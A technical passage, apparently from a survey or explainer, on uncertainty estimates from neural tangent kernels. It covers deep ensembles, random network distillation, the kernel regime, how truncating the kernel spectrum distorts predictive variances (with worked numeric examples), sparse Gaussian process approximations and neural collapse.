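so β has the role of the noise variance s² in a GP. He and colleagues had already used a penalty of this kind, but nobody had proved that a penalised network stays close to its linearised version during training. Existing proofs relied on the training error falling exponentially to zero, and with a penalty it doesn't. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show instead that the gradient of the penalised loss falls exponentially, which is enough.

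Their result covers only the posterior mean. The spread over random starts is still not a posterior covariance, because the penalty does not correct the mismatch between K and Θ. To get a full posterior, He and colleagues use both the penalty and the function δ, and add random noise to each member's training outcomes.

The penalty also differs from ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values. Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that weight decay and large learning rates, both common in practice, break the correspondence between finite and infinite networks.

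Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also propose subtracting the network's initial output from its predictions during training. In the infinite-width limit, the result no longer depends on the starting weights, so a single network gives the posterior mean. An ensemble of infinitely wide networks trained this way would have zero variance at every input. This extreme shrinkage occurs because the subtraction removes the randomness that the ensemble was measuring.

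### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses two networks and no labels. A target network g keeps its random starting weights, and a predictor network u is trained to reproduce g's outputs on the training inputs. The predictor's squared error at a new input is used to measure how unfamiliar that input is. The method was popular for years without a clear account of what this error measured.

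Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, give one for infinite width. Substituting g(X) for the outcomes in the formula for a trained network gives the predictor's error at x:

(u₀ − g)(x) − q(x)(u₀ − g)(X)

This is the expression for the random part of an ensemble member, with u₀ − g in place of f₀. The predictor's starting function and the target are independent, so their difference has twice the variance of either. Half the expected squared error therefore equals the variance of an ordinary deep ensemble at every input. (One corollary in the paper omits the half, but the main theorem includes it. The factor doesn't change the ranking of inputs.) The equivalence needs no labels because the ensemble variance doesn't depend on them in this limit.

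Half the average squared error over m outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of m + 1 networks, so both estimates have a standard deviation of √(2/m) times the true variance. That is about 45% of the true variance for 10 outputs and 6% for 512. If the target is a function like δ, built from the predictor's own gradients at initialization, the errors are draws from the posterior for Θ, centred on zero.

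In an experiment with 10 training points in three dimensions, Zanger and colleagues found that the gap between distillation errors and ensemble variances shrank as the networks became wider. They leave open what happens at finite width, where networks learn features. For example, the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent even though they share all their hidden layers. This independence is unlikely to hold once those layers adapt to the task.

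### Two sources of spread at finite width

In a finite network, the tangent kernel also depends on the random starting weights, so each ensemble member has its own q(x). *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separates the variance of the ensemble's predictions into function noise from f₀, kernel noise from differences in q(x), and terms for their interaction. As the width grows, the function noise approaches the infinite-width ensemble variance, while the kernel noise falls in proportion to one over the width.

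On a two-dimensional toy problem, function noise varied with a new input's distance from the training data, while kernel noise varied with the angle between the input and the data. An input far beyond the training data but in the same direction might therefore have high function noise and little kernel noise.

Kobayashi and colleagues isolated kernel noise by subtracting each network's initial output, and function noise by giving every network the same average kernel. The table gives the AUROC of each variance for linearised networks trained on 1,000 images. The digits network was fully connected, and the CIFAR-10 network was convolutional.

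| Source of the variance | Digits vs clothing | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs scenes (LSUN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 0.962 | 0.532 | 0.809 |
| Function noise | 0.978 | 0.510 | 0.764 |
| Kernel noise | 0.935 | 0.567 | 0.693 |

Function noise detected clothing and scenes better, and kernel noise detected house numbers better, although no score for house numbers was much above guessing. For scenes, the complete variance did better than either component. These results give no general rule for which source to keep.

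The researchers repeated the comparison with a much larger network, a WideResNet trained on all of CIFAR-10. Removing function noise raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.863 to 0.880 with squared error, but changed it only from 0.900 to 0.899 with the usual classification loss. They mark improvements at p < 0.2, which is a lenient threshold. They do not claim that their theory applies to this network.

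A variance computed from one network's kernel has no kernel noise, because it uses a single kernel. A finite ensemble's variance does include kernel noise, and the main term is the variance of q(x)y over random initializations. Because y contains the observed labels, the ensemble's variance depends on them, while the single-kernel variance need not.

### Are real networks in the kernel regime?

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks match kernel regression, as predicted. They generated 1,000 inputs with 15 coordinates each, rescaled them to unit length, and drew the outcomes from a GP whose kernel was the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer. They used two-thirds of the points for training and the rest for testing, and repeated the experiment 50 times with new data. They trained networks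 with hidden layers of 10,000 units by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002, for 3,000 epochs with one hidden layer and 6,000 with two.

| Predictor | Test error (RMSE), one hidden layer | Test error (RMSE), two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Regression with tangent kernel | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Regression with NNGP kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' errors were about three times those of the tangent kernel. A second hidden layer reduced the network's error by about 7% but barely changed the kernel's. Even a Laplace kernel, which is not derived from a neural network, had an error of only 0.104.

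Kernel regression had an advantage because the data came from its own prior, but under the infinite-width theory the network should have shared most of that advantage. The network's random starting function could explain some of the gap. In the infinite-width limit, it adds the ensemble variance to the squared error, and by He and colleagues' ordering that variance is no larger than the posterior variance of the GP with kernel Θ. Because the outcomes came from that GP, its posterior variance is also the expected squared error of kernel regression, about 0.063². A single network with the matching kernel should therefore have an error of at most √2 × 0.063, or 0.089, but the observed error is more than twice that. Incomplete training could also contribute, because the theorem assumes convergence and gradient descent learns slowly along directions with small eigenvalues.

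Liu and colleagues also argue that the NNGP kernel should not have done so well, because it describes untrained networks, which have learned nothing. This objection is weaker, since regression with that kernel learns from the training outcomes and corresponds to training the last layer on random features.

If the gap is not due to incomplete training, the experiment weakens the infinite-width justification. It doesn't test the local justification, which uses gradients at the trained weights and takes the network's prediction as given. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare variances, which could in principle rank inputs usefully even where the kernel's predictions are poor.

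Other tests suggest that the theory describes wide networks under suitable training, but often not the networks people use. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained fully connected networks with their penalty on several regression datasets, and the networks' predictions moved steadily closer to the linearised ones as width increased. Kobayashi and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent on 1,000 images gave ensembles much like the linearised ones, with AUROCs of 0.971, 0.516 and 0.789, compared with 0.962, 0.532 and 0.809 in the first row of their table. But Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that the convolutional networks AlexNet and LeNet differed significantly from their kernel counterparts at normal widths, and less when widened. Lee and colleagues report that kernel methods outperform finite fully connected networks but underperform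 convolutional ones, so the kernel regime also leaves out something that helps convolutional networks.

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tests uncertainty more directly, using a sequential decision problem in which the learner must balance trying uncertain options against choosing those that already look good. Setting this balance with assumptions from the kernel regime did only marginally better than a random baseline.

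Formal guarantees don't cover networks of practical size. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) calculates that its lazy-regime theorem requires 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons even for small examples. That width is sufficient but not necessary, so narrower networks may still stay in the lazy regime, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The GP can also give better uncertainty than the network it is supposed to describe. Adlam and colleagues compared a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with Bayesian inference under the corresponding NNGP kernel. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.283 for the network and 0.031 for the GP. On images of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, mean confidence was 0.72 for the network and 0.46 for the GP. The GP's uncertainty was more useful here because it did not reproduce the network's overconfidence.

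A more basic difficulty is that practical networks learn features. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes how, outside the lazy regime, the kernel evolves towards the function being learned, which can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) points out that for a network with one hidden layer in the lazy limit, the last layer's activations are random and stay fixed during training. The usual last-layer kernel would therefore contain no learned features, although the paper proposes another way to recover them from such a network. So the infinite-width argument is exact only where the kernel lacks the features that make a trained network's kernel attractive.

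### The local justification

Linearising around the trained weights avoids this problem, because the gradients come from the network after it has learned its features. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) likewise uses only kernels of finite networks. This approach assumes that the weight changes still plausible given the data are small enough for a first-order approximation to be accurate.

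For the network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·max(0, wx) with a = 2 and w = 1, linearisation becomes less accurate as the weight changes grow. Suppose both weights vary independently with standard deviation τ. At x = 3, the linearised output has a standard deviation of about 6.7τ, and the term that linearisation omits has a standard deviation of 3τ². The omitted term's spread is about 4% of the linear spread for τ = 0.1 and about 45% for τ = 1, even without counting draws that turn the hidden unit off.

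Data reduce τ more in some directions than in others. With a prior variance of 1, the weights' remaining variance along direction j is s²/(λ_j + s²). In the sheet-like cloud with s² = 1, the standard deviation is 0.13 along the longest direction and 0.85 along the flattest. The linearisation therefore tends to be most reliable where the data determine the function and least reliable in the flat directions, which supply most of the variance at many unfamiliar inputs. A smaller prior variance would make the linearisation more accurate, but only by assuming that large changes are implausible.

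The condition failed badly in Immer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, where the original network classified far worse than the linearised one when both used random weights drawn from the same Gaussian. The kernel variance was still exact for the linearised model, but whether it also described the original network's uncertainty has to be tested empirically, because it doesn't follow from the derivation.

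The last layer needs no such condition, because the output is exactly linear in its weights. But its variance treats the learned features as certain, and a network trained from another random start might have learned different ones. The full tangent kernel allows for small changes in the features, but not for a distant solution in weight space. He and colleagues note that some researchers attribute the success of deep ensembles to their members reaching such different solutions. If so, a variance computed around one set of trained weights will miss part of the uncertainty an ensemble measures, even if the linearisation is accurate.

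## What does truncating the kernel spectrum do to the variance?

The exact variance uses every direction in feature space, which is rarely a problem for the last layer. But for the full gradient of a network with ten million parameters, storing all the eigenvectors would take 400 terabytes, while storing 50 takes 2 gigabytes. Many methods therefore truncate the spectrum by keeping only the k directions with the largest eigenvalues. The other directions can be dropped from the variance formula in two ways, which can give opposite answers for an unfamiliar input.

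### Two ways to drop a direction

In the exact formula, v(x) = Σ_j c_j² s²/(λ_j + s²), each direction contributes its share of the prior variance, c_j², minus its share of the correction, c_j² λ_j/(λ_j + s²). Truncating the whole kernel removes both shares for every direction after the k-th:

v_whole(x) = Σ_{j≤k} c_j² s²/(λ_j + s²)

Truncating the correction only removes the subtraction but keeps the prior variance:

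v_corr(x) = Σ_{j≤k} c_j² s²/(λ_j + s²) + Σ_{j>k} c_j²

The extra term, Σ_{j>k} c_j², which we call the residual, is the squared length of the part of φ(x) outside the kept directions. We can compute it without the dropped eigenvectors, because it equals the squared length of φ(x) minus the sum of the squares of the k kept components. The correction-only variance therefore takes hardly more computation than the whole-kernel one.

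Each truncation is the exact formula with one quantity set to zero. Truncating the whole kernel sets the components c_j of the new input to zero in the dropped directions, which assumes that the function cannot vary along them. Truncating the correction only sets the eigenvalues λ_j to zero there, which assumes that the known inputs provided no information about them. The true contribution of a dropped direction lies between 0 and c_j², so

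v_whole(x) ≤ v(x) ≤ v_corr(x)

As k grows, the whole-kernel variance rises and the correction-only variance falls. The correction-only variance becomes exact once k covers all the nonzero eigenvalues. The whole-kernel variance is exact only if the directions with an eigenvalue of zero are included too, and truncating by eigenvalue always drops those first.

The correction-only variance, which is an upper bound, is never more than 1 + λ_{k+1}/s² times the exact variance. This is because it is too large by a factor of 1 + λ_j/s² in each dropped direction, and λ_{k+1} is the largest dropped eigenvalue. If every dropped eigenvalue is below a tenth of the noise variance s², the error is less than 10% at every input. The whole-kernel variance has no such guarantee, because it is zero for any input orthogonal to the kept directions, whatever the exact variance is.

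### An example with three directions

Suppose the eigenvalues are 99, 9 and 0, and the noise variance s² is 1. Conditioning on the data leaves 1%, 10% and 100% of the prior variance in the three directions. A familiar input has components c = (3, 1, 0), mostly along the direction with the largest eigenvalue. An unfamiliar input has c = (0, 1, 3), mostly along a direction in which the known inputs don't vary. Both have a prior variance of 10. The exact variances after conditioning are 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.19 for the familiar input and 1 × 0.1 + 9 × 1 = 9.10 for the unfamiliar one.

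| Directions kept | Whole kernel, familiar | Whole kernel, unfamiliar | Correction only, familiar | Correction only, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.09 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 9.10 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 9.10 | 0.19 | 9.10 |

Truncating the whole kernel to one or two directions wrongly gives the unfamiliar input a smaller variance than the familiar one, and rescaling can't fix this. At k = 2, the variance is exactly right for the familiar input and about 90 times too small for the unfamiliar one.

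Truncating only the correction ranks the two inputs correctly from k = 1 onward. With k = 0 there is no correction, and the inputs tie at 10 because their feature vectors have the same length. Keeping too few directions therefore reduces the contrast between the inputs, whereas truncating the whole kernel too far ranks them wrongly.

The usual checks on the known inputs would not reveal the reversal. At k = 2, the two kept eigenvalues make up 100% of the spectrum, and the truncated kernel exactly reproduces the kernel value for every pair of known inputs. The error appears only at inputs with a component that the known inputs lack.

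### Why a good truncation for predictions can be a bad one for variances

Much work on compressing tangent kernels aims to preserve predictions. In kernel regression, the data determine a fraction λ_j/(λ_j + s²) of the prediction along direction j, and the variance keeps the remaining fraction, s²/(λ_j + s²), of its prior value. Directions with small eigenvalues therefore hardly affect the prediction but keep nearly all of their prior variance.

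Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* how far a kernel can be compressed for prediction. They used a ResNet-18 image classifier and condensed ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, into 500 synthetic images. For each class, 31 to 41 directions accounted for 95% of the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues. Kernel regression on five synthetic gradients still classified 76% of the test images correctly and agreed with the network on 78%.

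The analysis measures the loss from compression as the sum of squared residuals over the training gradients. This is a sensible measure of fit to the training data, but it leaves out unfamiliar inputs, whose residuals can be almost as large as their prior variances. The experiments measure accuracy, agreement and squared error, so they don't show whether a variance from the compressed kernel would be useful.

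The same problem affects the common rule of keeping enough directions to reach 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues, which Miñoza and colleagues suggest as a heuristic. The guarantee above depends on the size of the largest dropped eigenvalue relative to s², but the 99% rule doesn't involve s². If the eigenvalues are 99, 9 and 0.99, the rule keeps two directions, which hold 99.1% of the sum. The correction-only variance can then be as much as 1.99 times too large if s² = 1, and 100 times too large if s² = 0.01.

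### Low noise and variances close to zero

When the noise variance s² is small, the correction is almost as large as the prior variance, which looks like a collapse. Suppose the eigenvalues are 99, 9 and 0.99, so that the known inputs now vary slightly in the third direction, and s² is 0.01. The exact variance is then 0.0020 at the familiar input and 0.0911 at the unfamiliar one. These are 99.98% and 99.09% below the prior variance, respectively.

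Yet one variance is 45 times the other, because the variance depends on 1 − R_k, where the correction ratio R_k is the correction divided by the prior variance. R_k is close to 1 at both inputs, but 1 − R_k is 0.0002 at one and 0.0091 at the other.

| Method, with s² = 0.01 | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0020 | 0.0911 | 45 |
| Whole kernel truncated at k = 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 | 0.55 |
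| Correction truncated at k = 2 | 0.0020 | 9.00 | about 4,500 |
| Exact, plus s² | 0.0120 | 0.1011 | 8.4 |

At the unfamiliar input, the whole-kernel variance is off by only 0.09, while the correction-only variance is off by 8.9. But the correction-only variance ranks the inputs correctly and the whole-kernel variance doesn't, so an approximation with a small absolute error can still be useless for telling the inputs apart.

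Adding the noise variance s² = 0.01 gives the variance of the next measurement, but it cuts the ratio from 45 to 8.4 because s² is five times the familiar input's own variance. Leaving the noise out is therefore better for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

#### The limit of zero noise

As s² approaches zero with k fixed, the fraction s²/(λ_j + s²) goes to zero in every kept direction with a positive eigenvalue. The correction-only variance approaches the residual Σ_{j>k} c_j², as Miñoza and colleagues note. With k = 2, the residual is 0 for the familiar input and 9 for the unfamiliar one. The limit still distinguishes these two inputs, but it is zero for every input that lies entirely within the kept directions.

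If the kept directions span the whole feature space, no residual remains, and the variance goes to zero everywhere as the noise s² does. The ratio v(x)/s² approaches Σ_j c_j²/λ_j, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance up to a constant factor. For the eigenvalues 99, 9 and 0.99, this limit is 0.20 for the familiar input and 9.2 for the unfamiliar one, about 46 times as large. Reducing s² from 0.01 to one millionth would make both variances about 10,000 times smaller but hardly change the ratio between them.

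The whole-kernel variance goes to zero with s², whether or not there is a residual. At k = 2, the variance divided by s² approaches 0.20 for the familiar input and 0.11 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar input still wrongly has the larger variance.

These limits clarify the proposition that Miñoza and colleagues use to formalize variance collapse. Under this proposition, if s² is positive, the variance is positive at every rank k, and they conclude that there is no collapse. If s² is zero, R_k approaches 1 and the variance approaches zero as k approaches the rank of the features, which they say destroys discrimination.

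The proposition is about shrinkage, so its first part doesn't rule out the more serious failures, in which a positive variance is nearly equal at all inputs or ranks them in the wrong order. The second part applies only when the noise is exactly zero and the new input has no residual. According to the proof, no residual remains once there are at least as many known inputs as features, but this also requires the centred feature vectors to span the whole space. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension, so spanning the space takes at least one more input than there are features. With fewer known inputs, the variance generally stops shrinking at a positive residual.

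#### When the noise depends on the rank

We have treated s² as fixed so far, but Miñoza and colleagues set it to the mean of the dropped eigenvalues, so changing k also changes the noise. If the kept directions account for all the variation, this mean is close to zero, and their method uses the mean of the kept eigenvalues instead. The zero-noise case in the proposition therefore doesn't arise in their method.

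The replacement avoids shrinkage but can remove contrast. The table applies the rule to the eigenvalues 99, 9 and 0.99. The variances include the noise, as in the published formula.

| Directions kept | Noise variance | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 39.5 | 45.9 | 1.2 |

With all three directions kept, the error bar for the unfamiliar input is only about 8% longer than the one for the familiar input. Most of the loss of discrimination comes from the noise variance rising from 0.99 to 36.3. With the noise variance fixed at 0.99, keeping the third direction would leave the ratio of the two error bars at about 4.7.

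The rule also makes the estimated noise s² grow with the amount of data. The eigenvalues λ_j are sums over the known inputs, so duplicating every known input doubles both the eigenvalues and s². The fractions s²/(λ_j + s²) stay the same, so under this formula more data of the same kind never lower the epistemic variance, and they raise the noise term. Estimating the noise from the network's prediction errors would avoid this problem.

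### When each kind of collapse occurs

If P(x) is the prior variance, the correction-only variance is P(x)(1 − R_k(x)). The conditions for shrinkage, loss of contrast and loss of ranking depend on P and R_k.

The variance is far below the prior variance at every input of interest exactly when R_k is close to 1 at all of them. This requires a small residual at unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, and a noise variance s² far below the eigenvalues of the directions in which the inputs have components. The variance is exactly zero only if s² is zero and the input lies within the kept directions.

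Contrast depends on ratios. For an unfamiliar input b and a familiar input a, the ratio of the variances is

[P(b)/P(a)] × [(1 − R_k(b))/(1 − R_k(a))]

Contrast disappears when this product is close to 1 for all pairs. If the feature vectors have similar lengths, this happens when R_k is near zero everywhere because k is too small, when the noise is much larger than the largest eigenvalue, or when the inputs have similar components in directions with similar eigenvalues. An added noise term also removes contrast when it is much larger than every epistemic variance.

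For feature vectors of equal length, the ratio between two exact variances is at most (λ_max + s²)/(λ_min + s²), where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues are equal, this limit is 1 and the variance depends only on the length of the feature vector. The variance can separate inputs whose feature vectors have the same length only if the eigenvalues differ, so a concentrated spectrum doesn't by itself destroy the contrast between variances.

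Ranking fails when P(b)(1 − R_k(b)) is no larger than P(a)(1 − R_k(a)). With the correction-only variance, the variance at b is at least its residual, and the variance at a is at most its own residual plus a fraction s²/(λ_k + s²) of the rest of its prior variance. The order is guaranteed to be correct if the lower bound at b exceeds the upper bound at a. In the example with s² = 1 and k = 2, the unfamiliar input's residual is 9 and the upper bound for the familiar input is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

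When the whole kernel is truncated, the residual has no such protective effect. An unfamiliar input that lies entirely outside the kept directions has zero variance, so it ranks as less uncertain than every familiar input with a component inside them.

R_k on its own therefore tests only for shrinkage. It can be near 1 when the ratio is 45, as in the low-noise example, and it is 0 at k = 0, where there is no contrast. A high R_k is desirable on familiar inputs, because it means the data determine the function there. In the example with s² = 1 and k = 2, R_k is 0.98 for the familiar input and 0.09 for the unfamiliar one. A rule that keeps R_k below a fixed threshold, such as the 0.9 proposed by Miñoza and colleagues, would reject this successful case if applied to familiar inputs.

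### Degenerate Gaussian processes

Truncating the whole kernel leaves it with only finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, which makes the GP degenerate. Quinonero Candela and Rasmussen introduced this concept in *Analysis of Some Methods for Reduced Rank Gaussian Process Regression* and showed that degenerate GPs correspond to inappropriate priors, a problem GP users have known about for two decades.

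*Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* (Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela, 2005) studies a popular example. The relevance vector machine predicts with a weighted sum of basis functions, typically one bump centred on each training input, and training removes most of them. The model is equivalent to a GP whose kernel has a rank no higher than the number of bumps that remain. Far from all of these bumps, every feature is close to zero, so the prior variance is too. The total variance there falls to the noise level, which makes the model most confident where it has no data.

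Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela tried basis functions that grow without limit with distance, of the form log(1 + ‖x − x_j‖²), but the error bars still failed to widen properly away from the data. They explain the general difficulty by imagining that we draw the values of a function from a GP of rank M one at a time, each conditional on the previous ones. The first M values can vary considerably, but they essentially determine the rest.

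Their remedy, augmentation, adds one more basis function at prediction time, centred on the new input. This cannot lower the predictive variance. They had to choose the new function's prior variance by hand, because maximising the likelihood would often remove the function, which does nothing to improve the fit when it is far from the training data. They used the variance of the observed outcomes.

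They compared the original model, the augmented model and a full GP on Boston house prices (about 455 training cases) and robot arm motion (2,000). The scores below are average negative log densities of the test outcomes. Lower scores are better and reflect both accurate predictions and suitable error bars.

| Data | Basis functions left | Original | Augmented | Full GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 27 | 0.469 | 0.408 | 0.219 |
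| Robot arm | 252 | −1.216 | −1.330 | −1.745 |

On house prices, augmentation did not significantly change the squared error, so most of its gain came from better variances. The full GP had significantly lower squared errors than both other models on both datasets. Removing basis functions therefore worsened the predictions as well as the variances, and augmentation only partly reversed this.

### Sparse approximations with inducing points

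Many approximations speed up GP regression by summarising the training data through the function's values at m chosen inputs, called inducing points. *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, 2005) shows that several of these methods are exact inference with a modified prior, which makes them easy to compare.

All of them use an approximate kernel Q, the inner product of two feature vectors after both are projected onto the span of the inducing points' feature vectors. The subset of regressors method replaces the true kernel with Q everywhere. The deterministic training conditional method (DTC) also uses Q in the correction but keeps the true prior variance k(x, x) at the new input. If the projection is onto the top k eigendirections, the subset of regressors gives v_whole and DTC gives v_corr.

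Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen show that the subset of regressors and the deterministic training conditional (DTC) make identical mean predictions and need the same order of computation. DTC's variance is never smaller than that of the subset of regressors, and it returns to the prior variance far from the inducing points. They call the subset of regressors' uncertainties "nonsensical". So for these methods, too, keeping the full prior variance improves the uncertainties with almost no extra computation.

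However, the upper bound depends on using eigendirections and can fail with inducing points. Suppose there is one known input with features (3, 3), the noise variance is 1, and the only inducing point has features (1, 0). At a new input with features (1, 0), the exact variance is 1 − 3²/(18 + 1) = 0.53, but DTC gives 1 − 3²/(9 + 1) = 0.10. The observation constrains only the sum of the two weights, but DTC treats it as information about the first weight alone. The fully independent training conditional treats the part of each observation that the projection misses as additional noise. Here it adds 9 to the noise variance and recovers the exact 0.53, with the same order of computation as DTC.

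A Nyström approximation also gives Q, by estimating a large kernel matrix from a subset of its columns. One early proposal used Q between pairs of training inputs but the true kernel between the training inputs and the new input. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen point out that this combination is inconsistent and can make the variance negative. With eigendirections, a dropped direction contributes c_j²(1 − λ_j/s²), which is negative whenever the dropped eigenvalue exceeds the noise. In the example with eigenvalues 99, 9 and 0, noise 1 and k = 1, the familiar input would have a variance of −7.91.

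Augmentation, which makes the new input an inducing point, also works for these methods. It restores the input's full prior variance and makes the subset of regressors and DTC equivalent. For a kernel with features, this adds a direction along the residual of φ(x) to the k kept ones. If ρ is the sum of the known inputs' squared components along that direction, the residual keeps a fraction s²/(ρ + s²) of its prior variance. The result never exceeds the exact variance. In the same example with k = 1, augmentation gives 0.19 for the familiar input and 5.26 for the unfamiliar one, compared with 0.09 and 0 without it. Together with v_corr, it bounds the exact variance of the unfamiliar input, 9.10, between 5.26 and 10. However, computing ρ takes a pass over the known inputs for every prediction.

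#### Variance starvation

Random features are another way to replace a kernel of infinite rank with a finite one. For the radial basis function kernel, the features are m random waves, and the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors approximates their kernel value. Unlike truncation by eigenvalue, this method keeps the prior variance about right everywhere. But when the number of known inputs n is much larger than m, the data determine all m weights, and the variance becomes small even far from any known input, an effect called variance starvation.

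Suppose there are 100 random features, every feature vector has length 1, and 10,000 known inputs are spread evenly over the 100 directions. The eigenvalues add up to 10,000, so each is 100. With s² = 0.01, the variance at every possible input is 0.01/100.01, or about 0.0001. Under the true kernel, an input far from all the known ones would keep a variance of about 1. The approximation has shrunk the variance and, because the eigenvalues are equal, also removed the contrast between inputs. Restoring the true prior variance is not enough here, because the residual outside the random features can't be computed from the features themselves.

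### Scores based on a network's gradients

The same distinction applies to methods that start from a network's parameter gradients. Projecting these gradients onto the span of a few chosen ones gives the Nyström form of the tangent kernel, as Mahowald and colleagues show for their synthetic images. The effect on the variance depends on whether the method then uses the true squared length of the new gradient or only that of its projection.

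In 2022, Deng and co-authors used a Nyström approximation to speed up the linearised Laplace approximation. Their method converts each gradient into a short feature vector and computes the variance from these vectors alone, so it truncates the whole kernel. An input gets zero variance if its gradient is orthogonal to the gradients used to build the Nyström approximation.

Local ensembles, a method for detecting extrapolation, instead discard the top k directions and score an input by the rest of its gradient. The top directions are those in weight space along which the loss curves most steeply. If we approximate the curvature with Gauss-Newton, this score is the residual Σ_{j>k} c_j², the limit of the correction-only variance as the noise goes to zero. In the three-direction example, the scores are 1 and 10 at k = 1, and 0 and 9 at k = 2. The score can't distinguish between inputs whose gradients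 lie entirely within the top k directions, but the correction-only variance can when the noise is positive.

Sketched curvature scores estimate the leading directions from random combinations of gradients, so they don't need to store a gradient for every training example. They keep a prior on all the weights and subtract a correction for the leading directions only. If the sketch recovers those directions accurately, the score equals the correction-only variance.

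#### The diagonal of the kernel

The most extreme truncation omits the correction entirely, leaving only K(x, x), the squared length of the gradient at x. Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) propose this as a measure of uncertainty in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*. They studied a network that uses a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. They derive the measure by assuming that all the weights fluctuate independently by the same small amount.

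This derivation correctly gives the prior variance, or the correction-only variance at k = 0. After training, the plausible fluctuations are no longer equal in all directions, because the data reduce the uncertainty of some combinations of weights far more than others. In the three-direction example, the prior variance is 10 for both the familiar and the unfamiliar input. For another familiar input, with components (5, 1, 0), it is 26, even though the exact variance with s² = 1 is only 0.35.

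The spectrum in this application makes such errors plausible. The average of K(x, x) over the known inputs equals the sum of the eigenvalues divided by n, so the largest eigenvalues dominate it. Kaplan and colleagues found that fewer than ten eigenvalues lay between 10⁶ and 10⁹, and that two directions accounted for 92% of the variation among the centred gradients. For familiar compounds, K(x, x) therefore depends mostly on a compound's position along the directions that the data determine best.

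Their evidence for the measure is a slice through a two-dimensional map of the compounds, where K(x, x) rose at the boundaries between well-separated groups but showed no such pattern where the groups were poorly separated. The slice doesn't relate K(x, x) to prediction errors or to compounds unlike the training data, though a compound between two groups may well be harder to predict. Since the kernel already reproduces the network's predictions well, with an average error of 2.24 kelvins against the network's 2.11, subtracting a correction for the leading few directions would be a natural next step.

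#### The last layer as a truncated kernel

Any kernel from a finite network is degenerate because it has no more directions than the network has parameters. For the last layer, the limit is the number of activations, often a few hundred, while there may be tens of thousands of known inputs. The variance can therefore be small everywhere even if we keep every eigenvalue.

Using only the last layer is also a whole-kernel truncation of the full eNTK, but it drops layers rather than eigendirections. It removes the earlier layers' contributions from both the prior variance and the correction. With the same prior and noise, the result is a lower bound on the full variance. The last-layer kernel cannot capture differences between inputs that appear only in the earlier layers' gradients, no matter how many of its eigenvectors are kept.

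## Why can familiar and unfamiliar inputs look alike before anything is truncated?

A variance that uses every direction in feature space can still fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The network learned its features to predict the training outcomes, so they may lose the differences that make an input unfamiliar, and the variance can't reflect differences that the features have lost. The separation also depends on the amount of data and the lengths of the feature vectors. Changing the variance formula fixes some of these problems, but others require different features.

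### Neural collapse in classifiers

Developers often keep training a classifier after it gets every training example right. The last-layer features then tend to settle into a simple pattern, which Papyan and co-authors named neural collapse in 2020. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues, 2023) describes it in four parts. The feature vectors of a class's training examples converge to the class mean. The class means become equally distant from the overall mean and as far apart as possible. The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean, and the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

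Three equally spaced class means form a triangle, which lies in a plane. In general, C such means span C − 1 dimensions, so the centred features have C − 1 large eigenvalues, however many activations the layer contains. With n training examples and class means at a distance a from the centre, each of these eigenvalues is na²/(C − 1).

Suppose there are 10 classes and 50,000 training images, with a = 1 and a constant noise variance s² of 1. The nine eigenvalues are each about 5,556, and the variance at a training image is 0.00018. If an unfamiliar image has a feature vector of the same length, but 1% of its squared length lies outside the nine dimensions, its variance is 0.0102, or 57 times as large. Neural collapse therefore makes the variance very sensitive to features that leave the subspace. However, the definition of neural collapse covers only training examples, so held-out familiar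 images may also leave the subspace somewhat, which would narrow the gap.

The result is worse inside the subspace, where the eigenvalues are equal and the variance therefore depends only on the length of the centred feature vector. A point halfway between two class means has a squared length of 0.44, so its variance is only 44% of that of a training image, although it resembles neither class. The variance ranks the two in the wrong order, which rescaling can't correct. The squared distance to the nearest class mean, computed from the same features, ranks them correctly, since it is 0.56 at the halfway point and zero at every training image.

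### Collapse in regression

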